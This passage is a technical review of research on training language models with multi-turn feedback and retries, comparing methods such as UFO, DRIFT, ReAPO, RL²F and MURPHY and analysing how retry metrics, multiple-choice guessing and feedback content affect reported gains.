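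Chung, Du and Fu (2025) had run a similar experiment four months earlier in *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with PPO on 8,000 maths questions. The model got a random number of attempts at each question, from one to five, and the prompt stated how many were left. A correct answer earned the full reward on any attempt. Their baseline was the same model with one attempt per question.

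On average across five maths benchmarks, a second attempt raised the multi-attempt model's accuracy from 45.6% to 52.5%, and the single-turn model's from 42.3% to 43.2%. That means the multi-attempt model corrected about 13% of its wrong answers, and the single-turn model less than 2%. Four attempts raised the multi-attempt model's accuracy only to 53.8%, so most of the gain came from the first retry.

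### The same loop on school arithmetic

Liu, Song and colleagues used the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as UFO, but trained it with GRPO on GSM8K. After every training step, they tested it on 1,319 problems, both with eight turns of feedback and with eight independent attempts. They compared single-turn training with multi-turn training under their two constant-reward schemes and their decaying-reward scheme.

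Over eight turns, all the models performed about equally well. On independent attempts, the multi-turn models did clearly worse under the two constant-reward schemes and only slightly worse under the decaying one. Liu, Song and colleagues plot these results without giving exact accuracies, so the gap is hard to quantify. Their three schemes are identical when a rollout has only one turn, so they in effect trained the single-turn model three times, which gives some idea of the noise. Averaged over training, two of these runs differed by about two problems in 1,319.

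GSM8K leaves little room for improvement, which might explain why Liu, Song and colleagues saw no advantage over eight turns. When Liu, Wang and colleagues tested their maths-trained models on it, the single-turn model solved 93.0% of problems within five turns and the UFO model solved 95.3%. But that 2.3-point gap would be about 30 problems in Liu, Song and colleagues' test, many times the difference between their repeated runs. The limited room for improvement may have shrunk the advantage, but it probably didn't hide one as large as UFO's.

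### What each group compared

Liu, Song and colleagues object that the UFO experiments gave the multi-turn model an easier test. They say the UFO group scored the multi-turn model by K-turn accuracy and the single-turn model by Pass@K, which would tend to be lower even if the two models were equally good.

They cite *Let's Try Again* (2025), a workshop version of the UFO paper, but their objection also applies to part of the later versions, where Liu, Wang and colleagues still describe a baseline that generates answers independently and is scored by Pass@K. The result Liu, Wang and colleagues highlight most, a success rate up to 14% higher, comes from a plot that includes this baseline.

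The objection doesn't apply to other results in the same paper. One plot compares models trained with limits of one, five and ten turns on the same five-turn test, and the multi-turn models peak more than 6% higher in relative terms. In another set of plots, the gap widens as the number of turns in the test increases from one to ten. It is less clear whether the objection applies to the table with the 79.7% and 88.5%. According to its title, every row reports five-turn success, which would make the comparison fair, but in the first version of the paper Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the attempts behind some of these scores as "independent completions". The objection therefore weakens the evidence for the 14% figure, but the other results still show an advantage for multi-turn training.

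Liu, Song and colleagues' own measurements have a different problem. The researchers report using a temperature of 0 for validation. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At 0, a model always picks the most likely next token, so eight independent attempts at one question should be nearly identical, and Pass@8 would be almost the same as first-answer accuracy.

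If that setting applied to both of their tests, the single-turn model's Pass@8 would have been close to its first-answer accuracy. Its eight-turn accuracy was close to its Pass@8, so seven retries would have gained it very little, which is what the UFO group found. The multi-turn model started from a lower first-answer accuracy and caught up, so it must have corrected more of its mistakes. Liu, Song and colleagues do not draw this inference, which rests on one reported setting. If they used a higher temperature for Pass@8, their results would instead mean that feedback helped the single-turn model about as much as seven more independent attempts. In either case, the multi-turn model did better with feedback than without it.

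In their DRIFT paper, Mu and colleagues made the comparison that Liu, Song and colleagues wanted. They trained models on the same problems with either single-turn PPO or UFO, then tested all of them over five turns with the same feedback and stopping rule. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on three maths benchmarks and three general ones.

| Model | Training | Maths | General |
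|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 34.8 | 57.9 |
| | Single-turn PPO | 44.6 | 57.9 |
| | UFO | 48.5 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 32.3 | 63.8 |
| | Single-turn PPO | 37.5 | 65.7 |
| | UFO | 39.9 | 72.3 |

UFO did better in both subjects on both models. Mu and colleagues also tracked the Qwen models turn by turn on MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems. Single-turn PPO improved the first answer, but afterward the model was "almost unable to continue correcting its answers".

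The tests also ran both models at temperature 0, which may have lowered the single-turn model's score. The history grows with each turn, so a model can still change its answer, but only if the complaint makes a different answer the most likely one. A single-turn model that gives one answer 60% of the time at a higher temperature would sometimes try another, but at temperature 0 it may repeat the same answer five times.

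Mu and colleagues also trained models by imitation, without reinforcement learning. For Qwen, imitating the last answers of multi-turn rollouts raised the five-turn score by 2.8 points on maths and 3.7 points on the general benchmarks, compared with single-turn imitation. For Llama it made almost no difference. Imitating last answers therefore helps less reliably than rewarding the model for reaching them itself.

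### Separating first answers from corrections

K-turn accuracy combines two abilities. Let p be first-answer accuracy and cₜ the correction rate on turn t, meaning the share of answers wrong on the previous turn that this turn puts right. A problem remains unsolved only if the first answer and every correction fail, so

$$\text{K-turn accuracy} = 1 - (1-p)\prod_{t=2}^{K}(1-c_t)$$

Liu, Wang and colleagues give the same identity in slightly different notation. The identity shows how a model can be less accurate on the first turn but have higher K-turn accuracy. Suppose model A answers 60% of problems correctly at first and corrects 5% of its remaining errors on each later turn, while model B starts at 55% but corrects 20%.

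| Turns allowed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 62% | 64% |
| 3 | 64% | 71% |
| 5 | 67% | 82% |

A is better for someone who reads one answer and leaves, but B is slightly better for anyone who complains even once. The five-turn score could hide a much larger loss in first-answer accuracy. With these correction rates, B would still match A over five turns if its first-answer accuracy fell to about 20%, whereas over two turns it could fall only to 52.5%. Readers can therefore infer very little about the first answer from five-turn or eight-turn accuracy alone.

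Results from Mu and colleagues suggest that this risk is real. On MATH500, their DRIFT model solved 38.6% of problems with its first answer and 58.2% within five turns, a correction rate of about 9% per turn. The single-turn PPO model solved 51.2% within five turns. Since it corrected almost nothing after the first turn, its first-answer accuracy must have been close to 51%. DRIFT therefore appears to have scored roughly 12 points lower on the first answer, although it scored 7 points higher over five turns. Its first answers were probably not much better than those of the original model, which solved 40.2% within five turns without any training. DRIFT learns only from the last answer of stored rollouts, so these inferences may not hold for UFO.

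A positive correction rate doesn't prove that a model uses feedback, because a model that ignores every complaint and answers again from scratch can also correct some of its failures. If such a model solves half the problems in a test 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its first-answer accuracy is 50%, and nine in ten of its failures are on the hard half. On a second attempt, it would solve 18% of all its failed problems. This is higher than the 13% that Chung and colleagues' model achieved on its second attempt, although their benchmarks had a different mix of easy and hard problems.

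The example also shows why correction rates usually fall from turn to turn. The model tends to solve the easy problems first, so the ones left for later turns are harder. Here, that selection accounts for the entire drop from 50% on the first answer to 18% on the second, so the drop isn't evidence that the model handles criticism badly.

Researchers need to compare K-turn accuracy with Pass@K for the same model, at a temperature that lets its answers vary, to separate the effect of feedback from that of resampling. Liu, Song and colleagues measured both for the same models, so their temperature setting matters a great deal. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) made a related comparison with a model that had no retry training. The model needed substantially fewer attempts to reach a given success rate when it was given its earlier failures than when it sampled independently.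 At least some models can therefore benefit from seeing their failures without retry training, and the UFO results suggest that single-turn training can weaken this ability.

### Gains from guessing

Retries are especially generous on multiple-choice questions. With four options and five turns, a model that knows nothing but never repeats itself always finds the right answer. If it guesses independently each time, it succeeds on

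$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5 \approx 76\%$$

of questions. If it picks one option and repeats it, it succeeds on 25%.

Now suppose that a model knows the answer to half of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its five-turn accuracy is 62.5% if it repeats its first guess on each question, 88% if it guesses independently each time, and 100% if it never repeats a guess. Training that only stopped the repetition could therefore add up to 37.5 percentage points without teaching the model any new facts. UFO's repetition penalty directly encourages this change.

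In the first version of the UFO paper, Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that five attempts theoretically guarantee a correct answer on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question. They say they kept the setting for consistency with earlier work. The guarantee holds only if each attempt avoids earlier choices. On MMLU, single-turn maths training lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's five-turn score from 75.2% to 66.8%, and UFO raised it to 85.2%. The same pattern would appear if single-turn training had made the model stop changing its answers and UFO had made it start again, even if its knowledge had stayed the same.

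The largest gains were on Mu and colleagues' general benchmarks, which are all multiple-choice. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the Qwen model scored 45.1% with single-turn PPO and 71.2% with UFO. In one GPQA conversation that they print, about an organic chemistry reaction, the UFO model answered B, A, B, D and finally C, the correct answer, with the same reasoning text each time. Mu and colleagues call this blind guessing. DRIFT and the untrained model both chose C on the first try, but they also relied on incorrect chemistry.

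More answer options reduce the benefit but don't remove it. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question. With ten options, five different guesses include the right answer 50% of the time, compared with 41% for five independent guesses and 10% for the same guess repeated. On MMLU-Pro, UFO beat single-turn PPO by 7.4 points with the Qwen model.

Most maths problems have too many possible answers for elimination to help much. The remainder problem is one exception, with only seven possible answers, so five different guesses would solve it 71% of the time. Without the multiple-choice tests, UFO's advantage in Mu and colleagues' comparison is 3.9 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. These gains are much smaller than the 13.9 and 6.6 points on the general benchmarks, but they are better evidence of improved reasoning after a complaint.

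### The disputed first answer

If retry training improved later answers without changing the first, a developer would have little reason to avoid it other than the extra computation. Results on first answers are mixed, and the newest are among the most favourable to retries.

Dao and colleagues published ReAPO, short for Retry-Aware Policy Optimization, in October 2026. It modifies GRPO by telling the model when its answer is wrong and asking it to "try something else". The method aims to improve the first answer by using retries to explore solutions that independent attempts might miss. Dao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with seven random seeds per method and measured first-attempt accuracy without feedback. ReAPO scored 72.9% on MATH500 and 13.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.0% and 11.5% for ordinary GRPO. The AIME gap is several times the standard error of either score, but the MATH500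 gap is less than two standard errors of GRPO's score.

| Study | Training method | How it credits answers | First answer compared with single-turn training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | PPO | Full reward for success on any attempt | Higher on average, lower on two of five benchmarks |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | PPO | Less for late success, penalty for repetition | About equal, perhaps slightly higher |
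| Liu, Song and colleagues | GRPO | Three schemes | Lower, least so when late success earns less |
| Mu and colleagues | DRIFT (weighted imitation) | Last answer only | Probably much lower |
| Dao and colleagues | Modified GRPO | Each answer by its own verdict | Slightly higher |

The two PPO results are weaker than they first appear. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that retry training improves the first answer, based on a plot of each method's best checkpoint (the saved version of the model that performed best). But their appendix plots the whole of training, and there they describe the methods as similar when the test allows only one turn. Retry training does no visible harm in that plot, and the gain may come from choosing the best checkpoints.

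Chung and colleagues' average of five benchmarks gives a small test as much weight as a large one. On first answers, their multi-attempt model beat the single-turn baseline by 6.7 points on AIME 2024 and 10 points on AMC 2023, another school competition. These tests have 30 and 40 problems, so the gains amount to about six problems in total. The model scored 2 points lower than the baseline on MATH500, a difference of ten problems, and 3.6 points lower on OlympiadBench. With every problem weighted equally, its first answers were slightly worse than the baseline's.

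Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each method divides credit among answers. In Ildiz and colleagues' two-attempt experiment, changing only the weights on the attempts determined whether first answers or corrections improved most. Methods called "multi-turn training" can therefore improve different things, and an experiment with one of them can't settle the question for the rest.

ReAPO scores each answer on whether that answer is correct, as Ildiz and colleagues' naive method does. That method's bias matters only if the goal is K-turn accuracy. Dao and colleagues instead want to minimise the expected number of wrong answers before the first right one, so a wrong first answer counts against the model even if it is certain to recover. They prove that scoring each answer separately moves the model in the right direction for this objective, under the simplifying assumption that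 the expected number of further attempts is the same after every failure.

Suppose there are four rollouts with up to two attempts each. The first succeeds at once, the second fails and then succeeds, and the other two fail twice. If each rollout's answers share one reward, as in Liu, Song and colleagues' simplest scheme, the wrong first answer in the second rollout gets an advantage of +1, the same as a right answer. ReAPO puts all seven answers into one group, so the two right answers get about +1.58 and the five wrong ones, including the second rollout's first answer, get about −0.63.

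In most comparisons of this kind, the model trained on retries writes more answers per update, so it might improve simply because it trains on more answers. To test this for ReAPO, Dao and colleagues gave ordinary GRPO twice as many answers per problem in one control and twice as many updates in another. On the smallest Qwen3 model, ReAPO still did better than both controls, and it reached their best accuracies with 39% and 31% fewer generated tokens, respectively.

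The difficulty of the training problems may also matter, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts with equal scores. Suppose a model's first answer to an easy problem is right 80% of the time and each retry succeeds half the time. With a limit of eight turns, all 16 rollouts in a group succeed about 97% of the time. If the reward is the same whichever turn succeeds, the model learns nothing from those groups, although a fifth of its first answers are wrong. In single-turn training, the same problem produces a group with both right and wrong answers about 97% of the time. A reward that falls with each turn restores the differences in score between multi-turn rollouts.

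This would explain why Liu, Song and colleagues saw the smallest loss with their decaying reward, and why a constant reward did less harm in Chung and colleagues' experiment. Chung and colleagues tested on harder problems, where rollouts with several attempts would still often fail, and they allowed only one attempt on a fifth of their training questions. No one has tested this explanation directly. But easy problems alone can't cause the loss, because Dao and colleagues also found better first answers with ReAPO on GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the arithmetic test that Liu, Song and colleagues used.

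The groups also summarise training differently. Liu, Song and colleagues average accuracy over all training steps, so a method that learns slowly but reaches the same final accuracy would look worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare the best checkpoints, which favours a method whose accuracy fluctuates more. The same pair of training curves could therefore make a method look worse in the first paper and better in the second.

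All the models in these comparisons of retry and single-turn training are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and some had to answer briefly. Mu and colleagues limited each answer in their training rollouts to 512 tokens. In one successful example from Liu, Wang and colleagues, the model had to add up all positive integers n for which (n + 18)/n is a whole number. It rewrote the expression as 1 + 18/n on the first turn, listed the divisors of 18 on the second, and added them up to get 39 on the third. The retries gave it room to finish a calculation that a model with a longer limit could have completed in its first answer. Some of the benefit of retry training may therefore disappear in models that already reason at length. Klissarov and colleagues' experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash suggests that such models can still learn to use corrections better, but the feedback in that experiment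 contained hints and not just a verdict.

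## For which tasks does feedback carry information the model needs?

Feedback consisting only of "wrong, try again" contains little information, so its value in training may depend on how much else the model needs to know. In an appendix, Liu, Song and colleagues divide tasks by how much a new attempt depends on what came before it. They argue that multi-turn training may be unnecessary when this dependence is very weak.

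### Complete and incomplete information

The remainder problem is a complete-information task because the question contains everything needed to solve it. In an incomplete-information task, the agent reaches an intermediate goal in each turn and builds on it in later turns. For example, an agent canceling a customer's order must first look up the order number and then remember it.

Liu, Song and colleagues express the difference with conditional entropy. H(X | Y) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer X remains on average to someone who knows Y. Let q be the question, h the earlier working and tool results, a the last answer and f the feedback on it. A task has complete information if

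$$H(X \mid q, a, f) \approx H(X \mid q, h, a, f)$$

and incomplete information if

$$H(X \mid q, a, f) \gg H(X \mid q, h, a, f)$$

The paper's formulas differ from these in two ways. They leave the question out of the left-hand side, which would make even the remainder problem incomplete, because nobody can solve it from "1" and "wrong" alone. The second formula also has ≪ where it should have ≫. The side with more history can't be larger, because extra knowledge can't raise entropy on average.

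A single message can still raise uncertainty. Suppose a model gives one of four options a 90% chance and splits the rest equally, so its uncertainty is 0.63 bits. If it learns that its favourite is wrong, its uncertainty rises to 1.58 bits, because three equally likely options remain. But if its estimates are sound, its favourite is right nine times in ten, and learning this reduces its uncertainty to zero. Its average uncertainty after learning whether its favourite is right is therefore 0.16 bits.

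The definition is useful only if entropy stands for the model's own uncertainty. A maths question determines its answer, so the entropy is zero for a perfect reasoner once it has read the question, and feedback could add nothing. A model with limited reasoning can learn from a fact that it could in principle have worked out, and it can be misled by irrelevant history that a perfect reasoner would ignore.

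### What "wrong" is worth

If n answers are equally likely, ruling out one of them removes

$$\log_2 \frac{n}{n-1}$$

bits of uncertainty. With four options, "wrong" is worth 0.42 of the 2 bits that the model needs to identify the answer. On the remainder problem, with seven possible answers, it is worth 0.22 of 2.81 bits. With a thousand possible answers, it is worth about 0.001 of nearly 10 bits.

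These figures apply to a model with no information about which answer is right. The message "wrong" is more informative to a model that answers "1" 80% of the time and assigns that answer an 80% probability of being right. Such a model gives "wrong" a probability of only 0.2, so the message carries 2.3 bits. A verdict is therefore most informative when the model is confidently wrong, provided the model acts on it. This may partly explain why such a short message was useful in training models that kept repeating one answer.

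Other feedback can rule out many answers at once. Suppose a thousand candidate programs seem equally plausible, and a failing test shows the input and the expected output. If only 50 of the candidates would produce that output, the message carries 4.3 bits, about 3,000 times as much information as "wrong". Or suppose a word problem leaves out the price of a ticket, which could be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 100. A user who supplies the price gives the model 6.6 bits that it could not have worked out by reasoning. If the user said only whether each guess was right, the model would need about 50 guesses on average.

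### What people's follow-ups contain

Liu, Song and colleagues argue that most multi-turn use is of the complete kind, but they offer no usage data. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*. To test how much of a conversation a model needs to see, they took real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM, and had four models answer the later messages with different parts of the history removed. GPT-5 then compared these answers with ones written from the full history.

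A language model classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as answerable without the earlier conversation. Deleting the whole history made the answers much worse, but quality fell modestly when Huang and colleagues kept the user's messages and replaced the assistant's replies with a placeholder. When the history contained the tested model's own replies instead of the logged ones, omitting the assistant's replies often made no difference. One-sentence summaries of the replies often worked better than the full text.

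The 36.4% is not an estimate of how common complete-information tasks are, because "Try again" makes no sense on its own but can belong to a complete task, while a new question on another subject makes sense on its own but isn't feedback. The comparison of histories is more relevant. It supports the claim that the model's earlier replies often contain little that the next answer needs, but gives less support to the claim that the first message contains everything. In one conversation, a user asked for the design of a storage server and only later mentioned that they would mostly use existing hardware and that some of the data was irreplaceable. In another, a user who had asked for references complained that "the second one is not working", which the model could understand only by looking at its own reply.

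A model's earlier replies can also cause errors. One user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and three turns later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from its old code, which caused a bug. When it couldn't see that code, it wrote a correct program.

### Information that arrives late

When a problem is missing a premise, a model has to notice the gap, ask about it and use the reply. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to do this with a method called GRIL. They took a set of maths word problems, removed a sentence containing a number from each, and mixed in an equal number of complete problems. If the model tried to solve an incomplete problem, the training program gave negative feedback. If it wrote "insufficient information", the program supplied the missing sentence. Each rollout had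 at most four turns.

Taking the base rewards as 1, a rollout on an incomplete problem earns

$$R = 0.3 \times 0.5^{\,n} + 0.7\,c$$

where n is the number of turns before the model asks, and c is 1 if its final answer is correct. On a complete problem, the model earns 1 for a correct answer and loses 2 for asking unnecessarily. Asking at once instead of one turn later is therefore worth only 0.15, much less than the penalty of 2. If a failed attempt always led the model to ask on the next turn, asking at once would pay only when the model was at least 93% sure that something was missing. One question and one correct answer take two turns, but the trained Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 2.9 on incomplete problems, so it often needed more than the minimum.

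The table shows the percentage of incomplete GSM8K problems that each model eventually solved. The second column of results is for models whose prompt warned that information might be missing.

| Model | Untrained | With warning | Supervised fine-tuning | GRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.8 | 21.0 | 31.6 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.6 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.0 | 44.6 | 48.4 | 52.3 |
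| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.3 | 66.7 | 63.6 | 72.8 |

GRIL did best with every model, but the warning alone accounts for much of the improvement. With Qwen3-1.7B, GRIL did better than the warning alone by 6.1 points here and by only 1.6 points on a second set of problems.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well models used the missing premise, by supplying it whether or not a model had asked for it. With training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 37.3% to 66.9% on problems where it had noticed the gap, and from 36.9% to 48.2% where it had not. Training therefore improved more than how often the model asked. Some of the gain was probably just better arithmetic, since accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems also rose, from 52.0% to 69.7%.

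None of the baselines used reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how much single-turn training would have achieved. A developer could also reward the words "insufficient information" in single-turn training, which might teach a model to notice gaps about as well. The model needs a second turn only to practice using the reply. The task is also easier than asking a person, because the model always gets exactly the right sentence by writing a fixed phrase. When Qiu and colleagues mixed the premise with irrelevant chatter, the trained model solved 47.2% of problems and the untrained one solved 12.8%.

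Users often supply missing facts without being asked. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split GSM8K problems over several messages. In one version, the first message asks the question and later ones add the conditions. In the other, the first message contains wrong numbers, which the user then corrects. By the last message, the model has all the information it would have had from a single message, but it often still gets the answer wrong. Chen and colleagues collected cases where models did not use this information properly, on problems they usually solved from a single message. GPT-4o traced at least 70% of these failures to the model's earlier replies.

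Their training method, RLSTA, uses the model's own single-turn ability as a guide. They kept conversations in which the model was less accurate than it would have been with the same facts in one message. For each stored conversation, the model then generated a group of G new last replies, and each reply earned

$$R = V + \frac{1}{G}\,S$$

V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. S is the geometric mean of the per-token probabilities that the original model would have given this reply after reading the whole problem in one message. A reply that makes sense only as a continuation of an earlier mistake should get a low S. Because the weight on S is small, a correct reply never scores below the group's mean if the group contains at least one wrong reply.

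When the conditions arrived one at a time, Qwen2.5-3B solved 49.3% of the maths problems before training, 63.6% after GRPO with only the correctness reward, and 71.5% after RLSTA. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 77.2%, 83.9% and 90.3%. The guide added less when the user corrected wrong numbers. In that setting, Qwen2.5-3B scored 73.4% with GRPO and 74.5% with RLSTA, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better without the guide.

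Another test suggests that these gains did not come simply from the model getting better at maths. With a language model playing the user, RLSTA raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multi-turn maths from 44.3% to 65.4%, while its accuracy on the same kind of problem in a single message fell from 78.2% to 75.4%. Its multi-turn coding also improved, from 22.3% to 30.9%, although RLSTA trained it only on maths. This is good evidence that practice with later turns can teach a model to use information that arrives late, at least when its own earlier replies are part of what makes the task hard.

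### Feedback that a perfect reasoner would not need

Models benefit a lot from running their programs against tests, even though a perfect reasoner could work out the results from the program and the tests alone. In a preliminary experiment, *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) gave unit-test results to models working through Aider, a coding agent. When the task came in one message, a single round of testing and rewriting raised the share of programs that were both correct and secure above 90% for most models, without extra training. But the feedback came from the benchmark's ground-truth tests, which users rarely have, and success remained lower when the task had grown over several turns.

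Researchers have also put such feedback into training. RLEF, a method from 2024, used PPO to train models on several rounds of coding, with rewards based on running the code. *MURPHY* (2025) adapts GRPO to the same purpose. The model writes a group of programs, and the training system runs them. Only programs that fail a test go back to the model, each with its error messages or failing tests. The model then writes a new group of repairs for each one, so the attempts form a tree.

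Each program's score is then updated using the scores of its repairs. Suppose program A passes 40% of its tests and its four repairs score 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while program B passes 60% and its repairs all score 0.6. One rule, MARS, gives each program the best score among the program and its repairs, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.6. Another rule, MERS, averages the program's own score with the mean score of its repairs. Without discounting, A gets 0.45 and B gets 0.6. MARS rewards a failed program that led to one good repair, while MERS favours failed programs that were nearly right or are easy to repair.

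*MURPHY* used the MARS reward rule for its results on two standard coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP. MARS gives a failed program with one successful repair the same reward as a program that was correct on the first attempt. Cheng and colleagues designed PrimeEcho to avoid rewarding the two equally.

*MURPHY* improved on the best earlier methods of this kind by up to 6 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 4.4 points on medium problems and 4.2 on hard ones when it had five attempts. The baselines there were the untrained model and three methods that also train on execution feedback, so the comparison tests how best to assign credit and does not show what a model gains from execution feedback over single-turn training. The tree also takes a lot of computation. With eight programs per group and three turns, the last turn alone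 could contain 512 programs, so *MURPHY* keeps only the attempts with the most varied scores before updating the model.

*COBALT* (2026) uses a simpler method, based on an earlier argument that code generation is "one-step recoverable". However bad the current program is, an ideal programmer could write a correct one on the next turn. The advantage of writing program a in state s is then

$$A^*(s,a) = R(s,a) - \max_{a'} R(s,a')$$

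which depends only on the rewards available on this turn. A bad program costs the reward of one turn and does no lasting damage, so training can improve each turn separately. This is close to Liu, Song and colleagues' argument that a model can simply redo a failed calculation. But *COBALT* still trains the model in later states, with a failing test in view. An ideal programmer could ignore that test, while a real model may need it to find the error.

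Shu, Cai and colleagues tested the value of such feedback more directly in *Thinking by Doing* (2025). They trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on maze puzzles, taxi puzzles and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The first message always contained the whole map. One version of the model had to write a complete plan at once, while another could make some moves, see the new map and continue. These rounds are steps, not turns, because they come before the final answer.

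In the tests, every model had to solve the puzzle in a single turn. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Training | Sokoban | Maze | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan at once | 49.1 | 75.0 | 38.9 |
| With interaction | 64.2 | 83.7 | 39.2 |
| WMAct | 78.6 | 88.1 | 62.2 |

WMAct, Shu and colleagues' method, makes two changes to interactive training. It multiplies the reward by the share of moves that changed something on the map, so a model that bumps into walls on 6 of 30 moves gets 80% of the reward. It also gradually reduces the number of rounds by resetting the limit to halfway between the recent average and maximum. If the model has been using 6 rounds on average and 20 at most, the new limit is 13.

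On harder Sokoban puzzles, the whole-plan model solved only 2.3% of those with a larger map and 0.4% of those with a third box, while the interactive model solved more than 40% of each. Shu and colleagues explain that a model planning without feedback has to simulate every move itself, and that training may reinforce false beliefs about the game if they happen to lead to success. The prompt also leaves some rules unclear. For example, it lists separate commands for moving and pushing but doesn't specify where the player stands after a push. The interactive model can observe this directly, while the whole-plan model has to infer it from success or failure.

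These results count against one step in Liu, Song and colleagues' argument, that a model doesn't need to experience earlier actions in training if they tell it little about the final answer. Feedback during training can teach a model things that remain in its weights and improve the first answers it gives later, even when the first message describes the puzzle fully. This doesn't work for every model or task. Training with interaction did not make Qwen2.5-7B, which lacked the habit of long reasoning, better at solving puzzles in one turn, and interaction alone made almost no difference on the taxi puzzles.

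### Later turns without live feedback

In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, both single-turn and multi-turn training made Qwen3-4B worse at tool use, and multi-turn training did more harm. The model scored 22.7 without either, 20.2 after single-turn training and 15.9 after multi-turn training. This is unexpected, because later tool calls often depend on the results of earlier ones, which should make tool use a clear case for multi-turn training.

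The training setup helps explain this result. Each version trained on about 700 examples for 20 epochs, with the same settings. In a multi-turn example, the model read a stored conversation up to a certain point and wrote the next tool call. It earned a reward of 1 if the call matched the stored one exactly and 0 otherwise. The training therefore included later states of a conversation, but the model got no feedback to read about what its own calls would have done.

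The two versions also differed in their problems and rewards. The researchers removed problems that the model always solved from only the single-turn set, and only the single-turn reward required a particular format. They suspect that the stored conversations contained errors that built up over several steps. They also found that the training examples had little in common with the test, but this can't explain the gap between the two versions, because both sets were about equally dissimilar to the test.

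In a later experiment, they trained the model on 2,600 carefully selected multi-turn examples, and it scored 39.4. But they had also improved the system prompt, which raised the untrained model's score to 37.2. Among other things, the prompt now told the model to stop when it had finished and to ask when the user had left out a necessary detail. The new prompt improved the score far more than the training did.

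A developer therefore can't tell from the division into complete and incomplete tasks whether a particular set of multi-turn data will help. The division describes what a model needs to know when it answers, but training also has to teach the model to use that knowledge. RLSTA also trained on conversations stored in advance and improved multi-turn performance a lot, so storing them isn't the whole problem. But RLSTA used the model's own earlier replies and selected cases in which the model could do better, while the tool-calling data came from existing collections and contained other systems' choices.

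Stored conversations have had a more favourable effect on ordinary chat. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) tested models on conversations whose last request can be understood without the history. The earlier replies came from GPT-4. A judge compared each model's answer at the end of the conversation with its answer to the same request alone. If the history made no difference, the answer given with it would win about 50% of the time. It won 40.2% of the time for GPT-5 Chat, 47.6% for GPT-5.2 and 53.2% for Qwen3 8B. Of the nine models other than Qwen3 8B, eight scored below 48%, so related but unnecessary history usually made answers slightly worse.

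Graf and colleagues then added synthetic conversations to the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model. They used imitation and preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but not reinforcement learning with a verifier. Adding 20,000 conversations to preference tuning raised the score from 35.0% to 44.2%, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following. Imitating 10,000 conversations raised it from 30.1% to 42.9%, but lowered the knowledge score from 66.7% to 61.4%.

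Much of this gain came from more chat data, not from having several turns. When Graf and colleagues cut a similar set of 10,000 conversations down to one turn each, imitation still raised the score to 40.2%, compared with 41.9% for the full conversations. With preference tuning, the cut and full versions reached 38.9% and 40.9%, so the extra turns added about 2 points to these scores. They mattered more when the judge compared the imitation-trained models with a fixed set of GPT-4 answers. The win rate rose from 10.0% to 16.9% with the cut conversations and to 20.7% with the full ones. None of the user messages in the training data responded to anything Olmo had written, so it gained from extra examples and practice with long histories, without feedback on its own answers.

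## Does feedback in words teach more than a verdict?

Feedback in words might improve training for two reasons. Users often explain what is wrong, so training with explanations is closer to how the model will be used. An explanation also contains more information than a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) points out that the usual training with verifiable rewards yields a single bit per attempt, which doesn't show which step caused the failure. A benefit from matched conditions should appear mainly when the finished model also gets explanations, whereas a benefit from the richer signal should remain even when the model gets no feedback.

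### A teacher that has the solution

RL²F, which Klissarov and colleagues published in February 2026, uses the same retry loop as UFO on ordinary problems with known answers, but replaces "try again" with a hint. When the student model answers wrongly, a second model, the teacher, reads the conversation and the reference solution and writes the hint. The teacher is told to guide the student without giving away the answer. For programming problems, it sees the results of unit tests instead of a solution.

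On the remainder problem, the student might answer 1. The teacher can see that 192 = 27 × 7 + 3, so it might reply that the product is right but the division needs checking. The student redoes the division and answers 3, which earns the rollout a reward of 1. The student is rewarded only for a correct answer, not for agreeing with the teacher.

In ordinary distillation, a small model learns from a more capable one, so the most capable model has no teacher. In RL²F, the teacher can be the same model as the student, because it sees a correct solution and doesn't need to be more skilled. It has to find where the student's attempt departs from that solution, which is usually easier than solving the problem. A developer can therefore produce feedback in words for any problem with a stored solution, without hiring people or having a better model.

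### What practice with hints changed

Klissarov and colleagues first tested how well leading models of 2025 used a teacher's comments without extra training. They gave three Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 several turns on four sets of hard problems in applied mathematics, grid puzzles, competitive programming and general reasoning. All four models failed on many problems even after several hints. On the applied mathematics set, HardMath2, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same first-answer accuracy, but GPT-5 did better over the following turns.

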